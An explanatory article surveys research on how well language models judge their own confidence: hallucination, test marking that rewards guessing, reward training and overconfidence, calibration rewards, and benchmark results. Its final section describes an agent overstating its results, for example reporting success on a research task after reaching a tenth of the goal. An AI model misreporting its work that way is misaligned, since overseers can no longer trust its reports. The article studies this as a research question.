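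They also show how bad confidence estimates can distort research results. GPT-5-nano judged whether sentences from the minutes of the US central bank favoured tighter monetary policy. The estimated effect of a change in consumer prices on the bank's stance was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only the labels the model was more than 90% confident in made the estimate worse, lowering it to 0.026.

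Adjusting Qwen's stated confidence afterwards can cut its error from 0.44 to 0.03. But Wang, Deng and Yang found that most methods of adjustment work by moving every estimate towards the average success rate. The estimates are then calibrated but, like those of the forecaster who says 70% every day, they don't separate good answers from bad ones.

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to options closely matched how often such options were right. The letters helped because they made each option a single token, with no alternative wordings. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt, and got worse when "none of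 the above" replaced an option.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether a model could answer open questions and then judge whether its answers were true. The model judged better after seeing several of its other attempts at the same question. The paper also describes training models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained this way on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Its estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, though its training had included neither. This is some evidence that the estimates depended on more than how hard a question sounds.

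### Why a language model guesses

A model can contain a good signal of its own ignorance and still state a falsehood as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Anyone who repeated the question could see from the conflicting dates that the model didn't know, but a single answer contained no sign of this.

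Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to both main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then:

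error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that they have in the training text. The proof is short:

1. The judge can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each kind of statement makes up half of the task, so twice its error rate is the fraction of errors it accepts plus the fraction of valid statements it rejects.
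2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/E. The fraction of errors it accepts is therefore at most the probability that it writes one of them.
3. If δ is zero, the model writes statements that it would reject as often as the training text contains them. Valid ones account for at most V/E of that, since each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors.
4. Adding the two fractions gives at most the model's error rate plus V/E, and a nonzero δ adds at most δ.

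Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is small. Suppose the training text gives no clue to a fifth of the birthdays. The judge can do no better than chance on those, so it gets half of them wrong, or 10% of all cases, and a calibrated model that writes birthdays will get about 20% of them wrong.

Developers can estimate how many facts a model is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. This estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published, in which the share of items seen only once is an estimate of how often the next item will be new. This lower bound strengthens a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

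Good calibration can lead to errors. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which represents its ignorance well. But if it then writes a date, that date will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues stress that this link between calibration and errors applies only to pretrained models. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

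Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a passable answer containing falsehoods.

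Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

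Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others.

| Confidence target | Points for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual marking) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | −1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | −3 | −20 | 60 |

If a test's instructions state the confidence target, one model can do well at every target by adjusting when it answers. Without a stated target, a model that suits a lenient test will do badly on a strict one. Kalai and colleagues want these targets in the tests that developers already compete on, because they think a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence. They argue from incentives and do not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from the way tests are marked.

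### What reward training does to confidence

Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which is highest on average when a model's probabilities match what it has learned. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. If marked answers appear in its training text, the best probability for A is 70%. Suppose, by contrast, that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. The model ends up writing A every time, with a token probability near 100%, but is right only 70% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes overconfidence as a structural consequence of this kind of training.

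Stated confidence has a simpler problem, which is that the reward is the same whatever number the model states.

In an early example, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice options after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning, as shown in a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Kadavath and colleagues found similar miscalibration in models trained on human feedback, though adjusting a single temperature corrected much of it.

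In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that training to maximise the likelihood of the data favours calibration, while training to maximise reward produces overconfidence. To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. Supervised training raises the probability of the right answers in a set of examples, GRPO rewards the model's own successful attempts, and DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

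| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer gets higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 81% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

These results are better evidence that supervised training improves calibration than that reward training harms it. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the confidence estimates, but the calibration error fell slightly in both cases, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The original model had also already been through reward training, so the experiment has no baseline without it. The supervised examples covered the test tasks, including questions about whether an answer was correct, so the 0.034 may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*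 (2026) found a similar pattern. GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy than supervised training but left most confidence values near 1, where they had been before.

Poor calibration made it hard to control how often the original Qwen model looked up documents. Xie and colleagues let it do so whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values lay in between. For the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 70%, the supervised model looked up only 58% of questions but got 95% of the benefit of looking up all of them.

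### Rewarding an honest number

If rewards for correctness don't encourage honest confidence, developers can add one that does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q, and trained it with:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the last part is the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best by reporting q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

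The Brier score alone would not achieve this. A model could write deliberate nonsense, state a confidence of 0% and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would bring the problem back. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while writing nonsense with 0% confidence would earn 0.

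Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on these questions and on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Familiar task: accuracy | Familiar task: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
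|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate trained predictor | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The figures for correctness alone are what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence. The correctness-only model's error fell on the familiar task because it got more answers right, not because its confidence became more informative, and its error rose on new tasks. Telling it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number only lowered its error on the familiar task from 0.37 to 0.34.

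With the Brier score in the reward, the model was almost as accurate as one trained with an ordinary reward, and far better calibrated. But its calibration error on new tasks was still large, at 0.21. It also gave conflicting answers to some questions in those tasks, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

The method is also limited because it learns only from numbers the model writes during training, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that nearly always states 90% or more will rarely try 40%, so, like the greedy gambler who never returns to the second slot machine, it may not discover that 40% would get a higher reward.

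*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that rewards for accuracy and calibration push the network in conflicting directions, so methods that combine the two rewards trade accuracy against calibration. The proof by Damani and colleagues does not rule this out, because it describes only the best end point, not the steps towards it. In the main experiment by Damani's team, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

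### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer a possible reason why calibration training works less well on new tasks. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

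Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, though the estimates now came from a probe instead of the models' words. The researchers then examined what the estimates were tracking.

They compared two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whether or not they favour the right option:

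consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if that option is wrong. A predictor that tracks consistency would give the same estimate in both cases.

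For Qwen3.5-9B, the results depended on the subject:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On many medical questions, the model reliably chose the same wrong option and greatly overestimated its chance of being right. Its estimates never fell below 25%, the success rate of blind guessing, although its accuracy was often lower.

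The likely explanation is how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic problems were similar even across categories, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology differs a lot from the others. When Yax and colleagues gave the models trained on arithmetic science and medical questions, the models' estimates also tracked consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, estimates shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

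Yax and colleagues think this happens because a model can detect how consistent its own answers are on any subject. It learns to use that signal early in training, and the skill carries over to new questions. But to know how often it is right about eye disease, it has to see graded answers about eye disease. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

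Text from the internet contains falsehoods, and a network can encode a false claim as firmly as a true one. A model may therefore be unable to detect an error that it makes every time, unless its calibration training covered similar questions. Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time is still useful in subjects where it is competent, because its consistent answers there are mostly right. But the check will miss cases where an agent is sure and wrong, which is when a person most needs to step in.

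People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in which people's confidence in what they had seen followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

The ten models were small and answered without reasoning first. A larger model might catch some of its consistent errors by working through the problem or looking up the answer, but this experiment did not test that.

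### When the model learns something new

A learner's confidence should also change as its knowledge does. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this by training predictors of accuracy on versions of a model saved early in its pretraining and applying them to later versions.

A predictor can do well on an ordinary test just by rating how hard each question is, because most versions know the same common facts and lack the same obscure ones. The researchers therefore picked questions that one version got right and another got wrong. A question's difficulty rating is the same for both versions, so it can't predict which one answered correctly.

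They used *Jeopardy!* questions to compare the agreement method with a best case, a predictor trained on marked answers from the same versions being tested. The scores for the model Marin 8B are again the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| | All questions | Questions where knowledge changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Best-case predictor | 0.890 | 0.825 |

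Over all questions, agreement did almost as well as the best case, but it did worse on questions where the model had learned or forgotten something. Predictors trained on earlier versions also fell short of the best case. Training a single predictor on several versions helped, probably because shortcuts that work for only one version became less useful. Developers who calibrate a model once can't assume that its confidence will stay accurate as it learns.

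### Where recent models stand

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues published their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they got 79% of answers right. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, but most were underconfident on easier ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

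In one test, models guessed the age at which someone would die and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. The researchers could calculate the true chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was 10%. Across all versions of the task, models designed to reason before answering had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others. The reasoning models did well, but most of the uncertainty in this task is chance, so a model could succeed by estimating the odds correctly even if it were poor at recognising which facts it lacks.

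AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), measures that more directly. Models answer hard factual questions or decline, and the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues with a target of 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, leading models scored slightly above 0. By about April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and by about September it listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

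The published scores and accuracy figures show how often two of these models gave a wrong answer and how often they declined:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

The later model knew more and gave fewer wrong answers. Yet of the 33% of questions it didn't get right, it declined only about a quarter. This does not prove that it was overconfident, because the scoring rewards any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, and about 74% of the answers it gave were right. Even a perfectly calibrated model would give some wrong answers under that scoring. A hospital that wanted answers only at 95% confidence would need the model to decline far more often.

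Artificial Analysis also ranks models by how often they give a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions they don't get right. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that this model came first for accuracy but 15th on that measure. The lowest rate in the later listing, 1%, belongs to the very small MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate means little without the accuracy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, so newer figures are not comparable with these.

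Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test of whether a model notices that its assumptions are wrong, which factual questions don't measure. An agent has to estimate the thermal properties of an unknown material and give 95% intervals. It gets a simulator of heat flow and the result of one experiment, and it can run up to four more. The researchers sometimes omit real physics, such as heat loss through the sides of the sample, from the simulator without telling the agent. An agent that trusts the faulty simulator has a misspecified model. In these cases, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting.

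Stated confidence can still be badly wrong in particular cases. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from random matching, but its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but its average confidence was only 67%. For five of the six models, confidence did not rise with accuracy. Repeating the test dozens of times does not make up for using only three texts, which Lee chose because their style misleads. The result shows that confidence can be far off when a stereotype misleads, but it does not show how often this happens.

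### Judging one's own long tasks

Small errors in confidence add up over a long task. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right 95% of the time. If it estimates its accuracy at 99% per step, it will expect an 82% chance of success when the real chance is 36%.

Lee cites Kaddour and colleagues (2026), who extend the findings of overconfidence to agents on multi-step tasks. An overconfident agent can mislead people who read its account of its own work. For example, it might try to invent a training method as good as the best one people have, achieve a tenth of that method's gain and report success.

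Someone who already has the better method can measure how far a result falls short, but on a new research problem there may be nothing to compare the result with.

An agent might overstate its results because it has misjudged them, or because its training rewarded reports that sound successful. If the network contains a signal that the work fell short, a probe might detect it, and better rewards might train the agent to report it. If the agent misjudges its work in the same way every time, the findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that the network may contain no such signal, and somebody will have to check the results independently.
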